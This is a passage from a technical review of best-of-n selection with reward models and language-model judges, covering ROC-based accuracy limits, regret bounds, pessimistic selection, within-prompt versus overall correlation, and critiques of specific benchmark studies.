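As *n* grows, the winner comes from higher and higher up the range of scores, and only the start of the curve, near (0, 0), still matters. Its slope there, *T*′(0), is the number of times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to be among the very highest scorers. If the curve starts at the origin, Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} A_n = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

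When 30% of answers are correct, accuracy approaches 81% with a slope of 10, 30% with a slope of 1 (no better than choosing at random), and 0% with a slope of 0. It approaches 100% if some share of the correct answers outscores every wrong one.

#### Graders that answer yes or no

When a grader only accepts or rejects and *n* is large, some candidates almost certainly pass, and selection picks one of them at random. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, conclude that false positives limit the accuracy selection can reach, while false negatives only slow the approach to that limit. They prove this for graders that make only one kind of error. When a grader makes both, false negatives lower the limit too. If 30% of answers are correct and the grader accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the limit is 81% when it accepts every correct answer but 68%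 when it rejects half of them.

The worry about false positives is still well founded. Qwen-PRM-7B, which grades individual reasoning steps, recognized 95% of correct steps in one benchmark but only 31% of incorrect ones.

In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyze yes-or-no verifiers using Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Interpreting the index also requires knowing the share of answers the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones has an index of 0.5, and so does one that accepts all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. If 30% of answers are correct, every answer the first verifier accepts is correct, compared with only 46% of those the second accepts.

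#### Why small n does not predict large n

Accuracy at *n* = 2 depends on the area under the whole curve, while accuracy at large *n* depends on one corner of it. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy with few candidates does not determine accuracy with many. For any grader whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of candidates, another grader can have nearly the same accuracy up to that number and then fall to zero, and a third can have nearly the same accuracy and then rise to 100%. On one GSM8K problem, their graders gave almost identical results up to three candidates and then diverged.

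Bell curves show how small the difference at the start can be. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines graders whose scores for correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with means μ<sub>c</sub> and μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with *n* and then falls. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

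$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose that correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Area under the ROC curve | *n*\* | Accuracy at very large *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | none | approaches 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | about 270,000 | approaches 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.72 | about 23 | approaches 0 |

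These graders would be hard to tell apart with two candidates. According to the paper, the formula for *n*\* gives only a rough estimate of where accuracy peaks. It also does not account for how many of the answers are correct.

Accuracy never declines if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The slope at each cutoff is the rate at which correct answers receive that score divided by the rate at which wrong answers do, so the curve is concave exactly when the share of correct answers never falls as the score rises. A grader that is calibrated on the given prompt meets this condition, and still would if its scores were transformed by any strictly increasing function. A grader that is calibrated only over many prompts together may not meet it, because high scores could still be misleading on some of them.

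### Guarantees from squared error

Huang and colleagues instead judge the grader by the values of its scores. They measure its mean squared error, ε², over the answers the model normally writes. They then bound the regret, which is how far the expected quality of the chosen answer falls short of what some better way of answering would achieve.

The bounds also depend on coverage, *C*, which measures how much the better way of answering relies on answers that the model rarely writes. If it means answering at random from the best 1% of the model's answers, *C* is 100. (A high value means that the model covers the good answers poorly.) Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there is a problem on which

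$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With *C* = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.25, which is a quarter of the range if quality runs from 0 to 1.

For best-of-n selection they prove an upper bound. Leaving out constant factors, and with *R*<sub>max</sub> for the highest possible quality, it is

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

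The part divided by *n* reflects the risk that no good answer is among the candidates, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The part under the square root grows with *n* because best-of-n selection can make an answer up to *n* times as likely as it was under the model alone. If the grader's errors are concentrated in a few answers, selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by up to *n*. With a typical error of 0.1, this part reaches 1 at *n* = 100, so the bound gives no information on a scale from 0 to 1.

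The best choice of *n* balances the two parts and leaves a regret that shrinks like ε<sup>2/3</sup>, more slowly than the ε of the lower bound. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n selection cannot avoid this slower rate on some problems, but that it comes close to the best possible rate under a stricter kind of coverage, which limits how rare any single good answer may be. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two kinds of coverage are the same.

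#### Sufficient but not necessary

A simpler bound relates squared error to the choice. If selection misses the best of *n* candidates, the chosen one must have scored at least as high as the best, so the combined size of the grader's errors on these two must be at least the real difference between them. That combined size can't exceed √(2*n* × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error over the *n* candidates. A small MSE is therefore enough for a good choice, as long as *n* is not too large.

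Grader Q ranked an answer of quality 0.6 above one of 0.9, for a loss of 0.30. Its bound is 0.33, so the loss was nearly as large as Q's squared error allows. For grader P, which divided every quality by ten, the bound is 1.5, but the actual loss was zero. A grader doesn't need a small squared error to pick the best answer. Multiplying P's scores by a large enough number would make its squared error arbitrarily large without changing which answer it picks.

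Huang and colleagues concede that squared error "may not be the tightest notion of reward error" but defend it as "arguably the most common formulation of reward mismatch".

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) gives a tighter bound for choosing among policies, or ways of behaving, scored by a learned simulator. The regret is at most the error in the *difference* between the scores of the chosen policy and the best one. This error, which psychometricians call relative error, is zero if a grader adds 5 points to every score. But it can be large even when the grader ranks the options correctly. P ranks a candidate of quality 0.9 above one of quality 0.5, but its scores for them differ by only 0.04 instead of 0.4, an error of 0.36.

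Pairwise error, an alternative to squared error, counts the pairs of answers that a grader puts in the wrong order. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that either error can be small while the other is large. For example, random errors of 0.01 in the scores produce a tiny squared error but scramble the order of answers whose true scores differ by less than that. The paper also proves that pairwise error, even combined with a measure of coverage, cannot give a bound on regret that holds for all problems. Unlike squared error, pairwise error does not reflect how much quality is lost with each mistake.

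#### The decline on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers to each problem and resampled from them to simulate best-of-*n* selection. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with *n* and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. At *n* = 8,192, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, was 5.6% less accurate than without selection.

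The decline depends on the grader. With ARMO-RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the same number of candidates raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 13.1%, though a smaller *n* may have raised it more.

### Errors among the top-scored candidates

With 100 candidates, the highest-scored one comes from the top 5% of the score distribution more than 99% of the time. Only 0.25% of all pairs of answers have both answers in that top 5%. A rank correlation over all answers therefore gives very little weight to the comparisons that decide which candidate is picked, and that weight shrinks as the number of candidates, *n*, grows.

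A hypothetical grader ranks 99% of possible answers perfectly but places the worst 1% above all the rest, perhaps because those answers contain a phrase it overrates. It still puts 98% of pairs in the right order, and its Spearman rank correlation with true quality is 0.94. In the table below, quality is an answer's rank among all possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

| *n* | Chance that a bad, overrated answer is among the candidates | Average quality of the chosen answer | With a perfect grader |
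|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The grader is nearly perfect with 4 candidates, about as good as random choice with 64 and far worse than random with 256. Nobody could tell this from the correlation of 0.94. Under the normal formula, a correlation that high would mean recovering 94% of the possible gain at every *n*. The formula assumes that the relation between score and quality stays the same all the way up, and that is just what large *n* puts to the test. (The same effect inflates the winner's score, which matters once somebody reads that score as an estimate of quality.)

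*Chasing the Tail* (2025) comes to a similar view from the theory of training models on a grader's scores. It traces most of the harm from optimizing against an imperfect grader to errors in the high-reward region. In one of its examples, a grader ranks answers correctly except that it reverses the order of the best ones. If it reverses the top 5%, it still ranks 99.75% of pairs correctly. But among 100 candidates, about five will come from the top 5%, and the grader will score the worst of them highest.

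In best-of-n selection, a grader must keep bad answers out of the top scores as well as rank good answers correctly, so the paper goes too far in concluding that ranking high-quality outputs correctly is sufficient. In the example, each score depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. Real graders can give a bad answer a top score, so a grader could order all the good answers perfectly and still fail in the way the table shows.

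Checking for this takes a lot of labeled data. With 512 candidates, the winner typically comes from the top 0.2% of scores, and a sample of 1,000 labeled answers contains about two that score that high.

### Pessimistic selection

The simplest way to guard against decline is to use a smaller *n*, which requires only the order of the candidates. Pessimistic selection keeps *n* large but gives less weight to high scores that the grader may have given by mistake.

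Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from each score and choose the candidate with the highest result:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Here α is an estimate of the score's uncertainty, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. α comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers from the generating model. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those in its training data, so a large prediction error marks an answer on which the reward model may be unreliable. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels.

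The method was tested on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the grader and the network trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any *n*, followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512, in percent.

| Problems | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
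| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty clearly reduces the decline. But the middle column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical answer, which did better than combining typicality with the score on two of the three sets. On those two sets, the score seems to have done more harm than good, so the results are better evidence of the danger of a weak grader than of the best way to correct a decent one.

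Subtracting a penalty also makes the choice depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose candidate A scores 5 with a penalty of 2, and candidate B scores 4 with a penalty of 0.5. B wins by 3.5 to 3. Doubling both scores is a strictly increasing transformation, but if the penalties stay the same, A now wins by 8 to 7.5. Yu and colleagues therefore rescale the scores and the uncertainties to the same average and spread before combining them. The method needs an uncertainty estimate for each candidate, a common scale, and a sensible value of λ, none of which can be derived from the order of the scores.

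As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose choosing at random among the higher-scored candidates instead of always taking the top one. Their algorithm computes a cutoff from the scores and a caution setting β, then picks each candidate above the cutoff with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. For four candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 and a β of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.45, and the algorithm picks the top candidate about 56% of the time and the runner-up about 44%. If every score doubles and β stays the same, the top candidate's share rises to about 63%. Soft best-of-n, a related method, also chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the scores.

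With a suitable β, the algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound, and this guarantee does not weaken as *n* grows. On GSM8K with OASST, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With ARMO-RM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than plain best-of-n selection. Huang and colleagues tuned β for this comparison but fixed *n* at 8,192 for best-of-n selection, so a well-chosen smaller *n* might have done as well. Yu and colleagues find the algorithm too conservative because it makes all unusual answers less likely to be chosen, including the unusually good ones.

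A developer can also check a grader's scores for problems before deciding how cautious to be. *Whether or Where?* describes a check on the highest scores that gives the same result after any strictly increasing transformation, and tests a rule for choosing *n* on held-out data. The check requires answers of known quality. The paper contrasts it with Best-of-Tails, which uses the shape of the upper end of the score distribution to decide how pessimistic to be. Best-of-Tails does not need labels, but a nonlinear change of scale would alter the shape it relies on.

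## Ordering the answers to one prompt

Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, but researchers often check a grader by pooling answers to many prompts and computing a single correlation between the grader's scores and the reference scores. A grader can do well on that check by giving high scores to answers to easy prompts, because most of those answers are good. It may still fail to identify the best of four answers to one prompt.

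### Prompt averages and deviations

Write *S*<sub>x,i</sub> for the grader's score for answer *i* to prompt *x*, and *R*<sub>x,i</sub> for the reference score. Each score is the sum of the prompt's average and the answer's deviation from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \bar S_x + d^{S}_{x,i} \qquad\qquad R_{x,i} = \bar R_x + d^{R}_{x,i}$$

Only the deviations affect selection. All the candidates share the prompt's average, just as essays with the same rater share that rater's severity.

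Here are two invented graders, J and K, which score three answers to each of three prompts.

| | Reference scores of A, B, C | Grader J | Grader K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.84, 0.78 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Medium prompt | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Hard prompt | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.44, 0.38 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Correlation over all nine answers | | 0.97 | 0.16 |
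| Within-prompt correlation | | 0 | 1 |
| Answer selected | | B every time | A every time |

Grader J has an almost perfect overall correlation, but its choices are exactly as good on average as random ones. Grader K gives answers to the easy prompt the same scores as answers to the hard one, so its overall correlation is poor, but it always picks the best answer. The within-prompt correlation, the correlation between the two sets of deviations, distinguishes the two graders.

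If every prompt has the same number of answers, the overall correlation *r* splits exactly into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_S\,b_R} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_R)}$$

Here *r*<sub>between</sub> is the correlation between the grader's and the reference's average scores for each prompt. *b*<sub>S</sub> is the share of the variance in the grader's scores that comes from differences between prompts, and *b*<sub>R</sub> is the same share for the reference scores. When both shares are near 1, the within-prompt correlation hardly affects the overall correlation. Landesberg sketches a proof that an overall correlation anywhere between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

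Sociologists met the same problem much earlier. A correlation between group averages can even have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals, as William Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). American states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, although foreign-born people were more likely than others to be illiterate.

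### A test with 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured the gap on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote two of them under the same instructions and a third under different instructions, and the larger Llama-405B wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100.

Two of the measures concern only the candidate the grader picks. Top-1 accuracy is how often the grader's first choice has the highest reference score. Recovery is again the grader's gain over random choice divided by a perfect grader's gain, with reference scores used as the measure of quality.

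| Measure | GPT-5 | 95% interval | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | not given | 0 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% | 0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% | 25% |

Other figures in the paper imply that the average reference score was about 0.76 for random choices, 0.78 for GPT-5's choices and 0.85 for the best candidates. Selecting with GPT-5 therefore gained about 0.02 of a possible 0.09.

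Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Given these shares, the formula attributes about 0.41 of the overall correlation to prompt averages and only 0.06 to the order of the answers to each prompt. A judge with the same agreement on prompt averages would still have an overall correlation of 0.41 if it had no ability to choose between answers to the same prompt, and only 0.63 if its deviations from those averages matched those in the reference scores perfectly. Many readers would call both correlations moderate, even though they correspond to useless and perfect selection.

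The share of reference variance that comes from differences between prompts varies by task. It was only 30% on a set of 512 mathematics prompts with 32 answers each, where the reference score was either right or wrong. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, so the gap was smaller. Recovery was still only 30%, which suggests that a small gap between the two correlations does not indicate a good grader.

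#### Five judges

Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge had a higher overall correlation than within-prompt correlation. But overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, while within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. This somewhat weakens the case against overall correlation. When several judges score the same answers, a better judge is likely to be better at both tasks, so a developer who only wanted to pick the best of these judges would have lost nothing by using the overall figure. However, it would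 have been a poor guide to how much of the available gain the chosen judge would recover. Claude Sonnet 4 had an overall correlation of 0.59 and still missed more than half of that gain.

#### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibrating scores while preserving their order should improve the overall correlation without improving selection. Landesberg checked this with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with a fitted value that never falls as the raw score rises.

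Averaged over the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% of its original value, while recovery fell by about 0.3 percentage points. This small drop may come from new ties, since isotonic regression can give neighboring scores the same fitted value. A team that tracked only the overall correlation would have thought its judge had become much better at choosing answers.

The within-prompt correlation also rose, by about 10%, although the order of the answers had hardly changed. An ordinary correlation does not measure order, even after the prompt averages are removed.

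Landesberg also tried an adjustment that used each answer's length, which can reorder the candidates. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges put a smaller share of untied pairs in the right order. Landesberg attributes the gain to tie-breaking and adds that length broke the ties without regard to quality. That can't fully explain the gain, because a random choice among tied answers already gets their average quality. Breaking ties by length helps only if length is related to the reference scores.

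#### Comparison with the normal formula

If every prompt has the same spread and correlation, the normal formula predicts that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, which is 27% for GPT-5 in the main test. Actual recovery was 21.0%. The formula is off by less than 6 points for each of the five judges. Landesberg suggests that ties, unusual extreme scores and uneven noise caused the shortfall in the main test, but did not measure how much each contributed.

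The formula does much worse on other data. When GPT-4.1-nano judged answers whose reference scores came from GPT-5.2, its within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but its recovery was only 2%. On samples from two public benchmarks, the within-prompt correlations were nearly identical, at 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, but recovery was 86.7% for RewardBench 2 and 49.5% for HelpSteer2.

Landesberg also includes a table showing that best-of-4 selection needs a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 for a recovery of 25%, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. The main result contradicts the first figure, because a correlation of 0.27 produced a recovery of only 21.0%. The proposed rule that selection becomes useful at around 0.4 is a reasonable rough guide for this dataset. For other datasets, it is better to measure recovery directly, which takes the same labeled answers.

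### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg used stored reference scores and describes them only as labels released with the answers. They probably come from an earlier project, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which started from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and used the same models to write the answers. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people, and its judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyzed a public sample of the project's data and reports that its documentation gives the two models the same roles.

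Landesberg's later paper says its judge was the same version of GPT-5 that supplied the earlier labels. If both descriptions are right, the correlation of 0.47 measures how well GPT-5 agrees with itself, and it is oddly low for that, given that GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 on the smaller sample. Landesberg also reports running the judge at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but Landesberg and Narayan say this setting was not available for GPT-5 when they did their experiments. The scores in the later paper may have come from GPT-4.1-nano instead, but neither paper gives enough information to be sure.

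The later paper could also mislead readers into thinking that people labeled the main benchmark, when apparently they did not. In an appendix, Landesberg presents a test against GPT-5.2's labels as evidence that the gap is "not specific to human labels".

If GPT-5 did supply the labels, they probably favor OpenAI's judges, since models from one company may share preferences and mistakes. GPT-5.2's 69.4% recovery would then reflect both its agreement with GPT-5 and its ability to find better answers. The comparison has no human ratings that could separate the two.

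The labels also contain random noise, because Landesberg and Narayan scored each answer only once and ran GPT-5 at temperature 1, which makes its scores vary from one run to the next. Averaging four answers removes much of this noise, so the noise affects the prompt averages less than the deviations. Noisy labels therefore widen the gap between overall and within-prompt correlation even if the judge is perfect. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, a judge that always gave an answer's true quality would have a within-prompt correlation of 0.71 and, under the normal formula, a recovery of 71%. GPT-5.2's figures are close to these, so its true recovery could be much higher than the table suggests. Scoring a sample of the answers several times would have shown how much noise there was.

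These doubts don't affect the algebra of the split, but they do mean that 21.0% is one researcher's estimate for one judge, not a general figure for language-model judges. It estimates how much of a gain that judge achieved, as measured by another model.

### The choice of candidates

The dataset also contained a deliberately bad answer to every prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main test. Including it changed every measure.

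| Candidates | Overall correlation | Untied pairs in the right order | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four and a bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge was no better at choosing among the ordinary answers, but it correctly ordered 98.2% of the untied pairs that contained a bad one. Recovery rose too because it measures the gain over random choice, and random choice now picked the bad answer a fifth of the time. A test therefore has to compare answers within prompts and also use candidates that are as similar to each other as those the grader will choose among in use.

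Using the public sample, Sood compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the judge ordered 22 of the 26 pairs correctly (85%), excluding those it scored as ties. But 18 of the 26 pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer. The judge ordered all 18 of those correctly, but only four of the other eight. Eight pairs are far too few to show that the judge was guessing, but the 85% is not evidence that it could choose between ordinary answers.

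In most uses of best-of-n selection, one model writes all the candidates under the same instructions. In Landesberg's main test, however, the four candidates came from three setups. If the larger model's answers are usually better, a judge can pick better answers by recognizing that model's style, which does not help when all the candidates come from the same model.

Landesberg ran a small pilot that is closer to normal use. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main test, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, and recovery was 2.2%. GPT-4.1-mini had recovered 43.6% in the five-judge comparison, so the pilot suggests that choosing among one model's answers is much harder. However, the reference judge also changed, and the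 pilot is too small to show whether recovery is really close to zero. The margin of error on top-1 accuracy is well over ten points in each direction.

### Measures of ordering

Several measures compare a grader's order for one prompt's answers with the reference order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the grader puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties it gives the same information as pairwise accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1. Top-1 accuracy and recovery depend only on which answer the grader ranks first.

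Suppose that answers A, B, C and D have reference scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.35. Three invented graders rank them as follows.

| Grader | Order | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Picks the best? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | B, A, C, D | 83% | 0.67 | no | 80% |
| V | A, D, C, B | 50% | 0 | yes | 100% |
| W | D, A, B, C | 50% | 0 | no | −120% |

Graders V and W have the same pairwise accuracy, but V picks the best answer and W picks the worst, because pairwise accuracy gives the order of the losing candidates as much weight as the comparisons that decide the winner. Top-1 accuracy treats U and W alike, although U's choice is almost as good as the best answer. Recovery reflects the difference between their choices, so it is usually the most informative of the four measures for selection.

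Recovery depends on the sizes of the reference scores, so an increasing but nonlinear change in the reference scale can alter it, while pairwise accuracy and top-1 accuracy stay the same. If the reference scores come from a rating scale with uneven steps, recovery partly reflects that unevenness. Averaging recovery over prompts gives the most weight to prompts on which the candidates differ most. This is appropriate if the aim is to gain as much quality as possible, but it can hide poor choices on prompts with small differences.

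The measures also have different baselines, so comparing their raw values directly is misleading. Under the normal model, a weak grader with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 has a pairwise accuracy of 59%, a top-1 accuracy of about 35% with four candidates, and a recovery of 27%.

A pairwise measure can also mix prompts. Sood formed 111,400 pairs from 480 labeled answers and found that the judge ordered 73.6% of the untied pairs correctly. A single model setup wrote all 480 answers, apparently one for each prompt, so these pairs compare answers to different prompts. A judge could do well on them by recognizing easy prompts, as grader J did. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at scoring them on an absolute scale. That may be true, but most of these pairs do not test whether the judge can compare answers to the same prompt, which best-of-n selection requires.

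#### Pairwise and four-way accuracy on RMGAP

*RMGAP* tests 24 reward-model setups on choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Each of its 1,097 items started as an ordinary prompt, to which language models wrote four answers in styles ranging from casual to highly technical. Another model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, worded so that only that answer was right. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request for a talk for teenagers calls for a long, casual one.

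The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, compared with 69.77% for the much larger Qwen3-235B, which ranked all four answers at once. Qwen3-235B had the best four-way accuracy, but its lead was also negligible, at 49.27% compared with 49.16% for Skywork.

| Grader | Pairwise accuracy | Four-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
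| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking all four | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The paper's figures give little support to its conclusion that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily lead to good best-of-n selection. To pick the right answer from four, a grader must score it above three wrong ones. These three comparisons are not independent, because the right answer takes part in all of them. If they were, a grader with a pairwise accuracy of 70% would win all three only 34% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a pairwise accuracy of 70% implies a four-way accuracy of about 47%, and the best graders did slightly better than that. The drop from 70% to 49% therefore mostly reflects the larger number of wrong answers,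 not a separate weakness in picking the best answer.

One grader, Qwen2.5-7B, was below chance on both measures when it scored each answer alone, with a pairwise accuracy of 43.8% and a four-way accuracy of 20.0%. The benchmark counts a tie as a mistake, whereas breaking ties at random would sometimes pick the right answer.

*RMGAP* also measures how often a grader ranks all the answers in the same order for three wordings of a prompt. Skywork did so for 58% of prompts and Qwen3-235B for only 16%, although the two were equally accurate. The test is very strict because the three wrong answers have no correct order among themselves, so a grader can fail by rearranging them even if it picks the same winner each time. How often the winner changed would be a more useful measure for best-of-n selection.

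#### Predicting selection from pairwise accuracy

Ma, Gao and colleagues (*Personalized RewardBench*, 2026) checked whether pairwise accuracy predicts which reward models select well. Their benchmark consists of pairs of answers, one of which meets a particular user's stated wishes. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, then had each model choose the best of 16 answers and ranked the models again by the quality of their choices.

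The two rankings of the six models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26. A version of Kendall's tau that gives the top places more weight was 0.34. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, a search-engine measure that also emphasizes the top of the list, was 0.92. The last figure looks much better partly because that measure can be high even for a poor ordering, while the other two average zero for random orderings.

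Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts selection well. Its Spearman correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of the two earlier benchmarks they tested. But with six models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance. They argue that the rankings are reliable because about a thousand pairs went into each model's accuracy in each subject area. That makes each accuracy precise, but the small number of models still limits what the results can show about how accuracy relates to selection.

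### When overall agreement is the right check

Overall agreement is a suitable check when a decision compares answers to different prompts. A company might want to find the customer questions that its chatbot handles worst, or send the weakest tenth of all its answers to human reviewers. The grader then also has to detect differences between prompts. Grader J would do this well, and grader K would be useless because it gives the easy and the hard prompt the same scores.

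Landesberg also considers overall agreement suitable for ranking whole systems, because errors on single prompts average out. Suppose system A's answers are better than system B's by 0.02 on average, and the difference between the grader's scores for their answers to each prompt varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.2. The grader scores A's answer higher on only 54% of prompts. Over 2,500 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 0.004, so the grader will almost certainly rank A first.

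Landesberg and Narayan's results fit this. They used GPT-4.1-nano to rank five systems by average score, and even without recalibration it put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order. This is the same model that recovered only 2% of the available gain when Landesberg had it choose among answers to single prompts. (The reference scores were different, and one of the five systems was deliberately bad and easy to place.)

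But if all the systems answer the same prompts, prompt difficulty cancels out in comparisons of their averages. A high overall correlation that comes mainly from prompt difficulty is then weak evidence that the grader will rank the systems correctly. A more direct check is to compare the grader's average score for each system with that system's average reference score. Overall agreement matters more when the systems answer different prompts, as when two versions of a chatbot serve different customers, because one version may have received easier questions.

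Averaging over more prompts does not remove a grader's bias toward some systems, and this bias capped a single judge's reliability in Anand's study. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated GPT-4.1-nano's scores on ordinary answers and applied the adjustment to the deliberately unhelpful system. The adjusted scores overstated that system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system still came last because its answers were so bad, but an error of that size could easily have reversed the order of two closely matched systems.

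## Scoring alone, comparing in pairs, and ties

A grader that can tell two answers apart may still give them the same score. Suppose its exact scores for three answers would be 87, 86 and 84, but it reports only multiples of five. All three get 85, and the choice among them is random.

For two candidates of unequal quality, the cost is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the share of pairs that the grader ties, and *a* the share of the other pairs that it puts in the right order. If a random choice settles the ties and every pair differs by the same amount, then

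$$\text{recovery} = (1-t)(2a-1)$$

A grader with 75% accuracy and no ties recovers 50% of the possible gain. If it ties 60% of pairs and keeps the same accuracy on the rest, it recovers 20%.

In Landesberg's main benchmark, GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in only 16.1%. For 99% of 500 sampled prompts, at least two of the four answers shared the top score.

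GPT-5 usually gave the answers to one prompt the same few scores, which was a bigger problem than the number of levels on the scale. Landesberg simulated a judge with a fixed amount of noise and varied only the scale. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with ten and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels therefore lowered recovery by less than three points, provided the scores spread out over them. Landesberg also rounded GPT-5's scores to 20 levels, found that recovery stayed the same, and concluded that coarse scales did not fully explain the problem. But the scores already took only about 20 values, so rounding could hardly have changed recovery.

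### Scores that bunch near the top

Other judges' scores also bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. GPT-4's preferences determined which answer counted as better. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the worse answers an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10.

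The table shows how three of the judges ordered the pairs on two scales, in percent of pairs.

| Judge | 1 to 5: right, tied, wrong | 1 to 10: right, tied, wrong |
|---|---|---|
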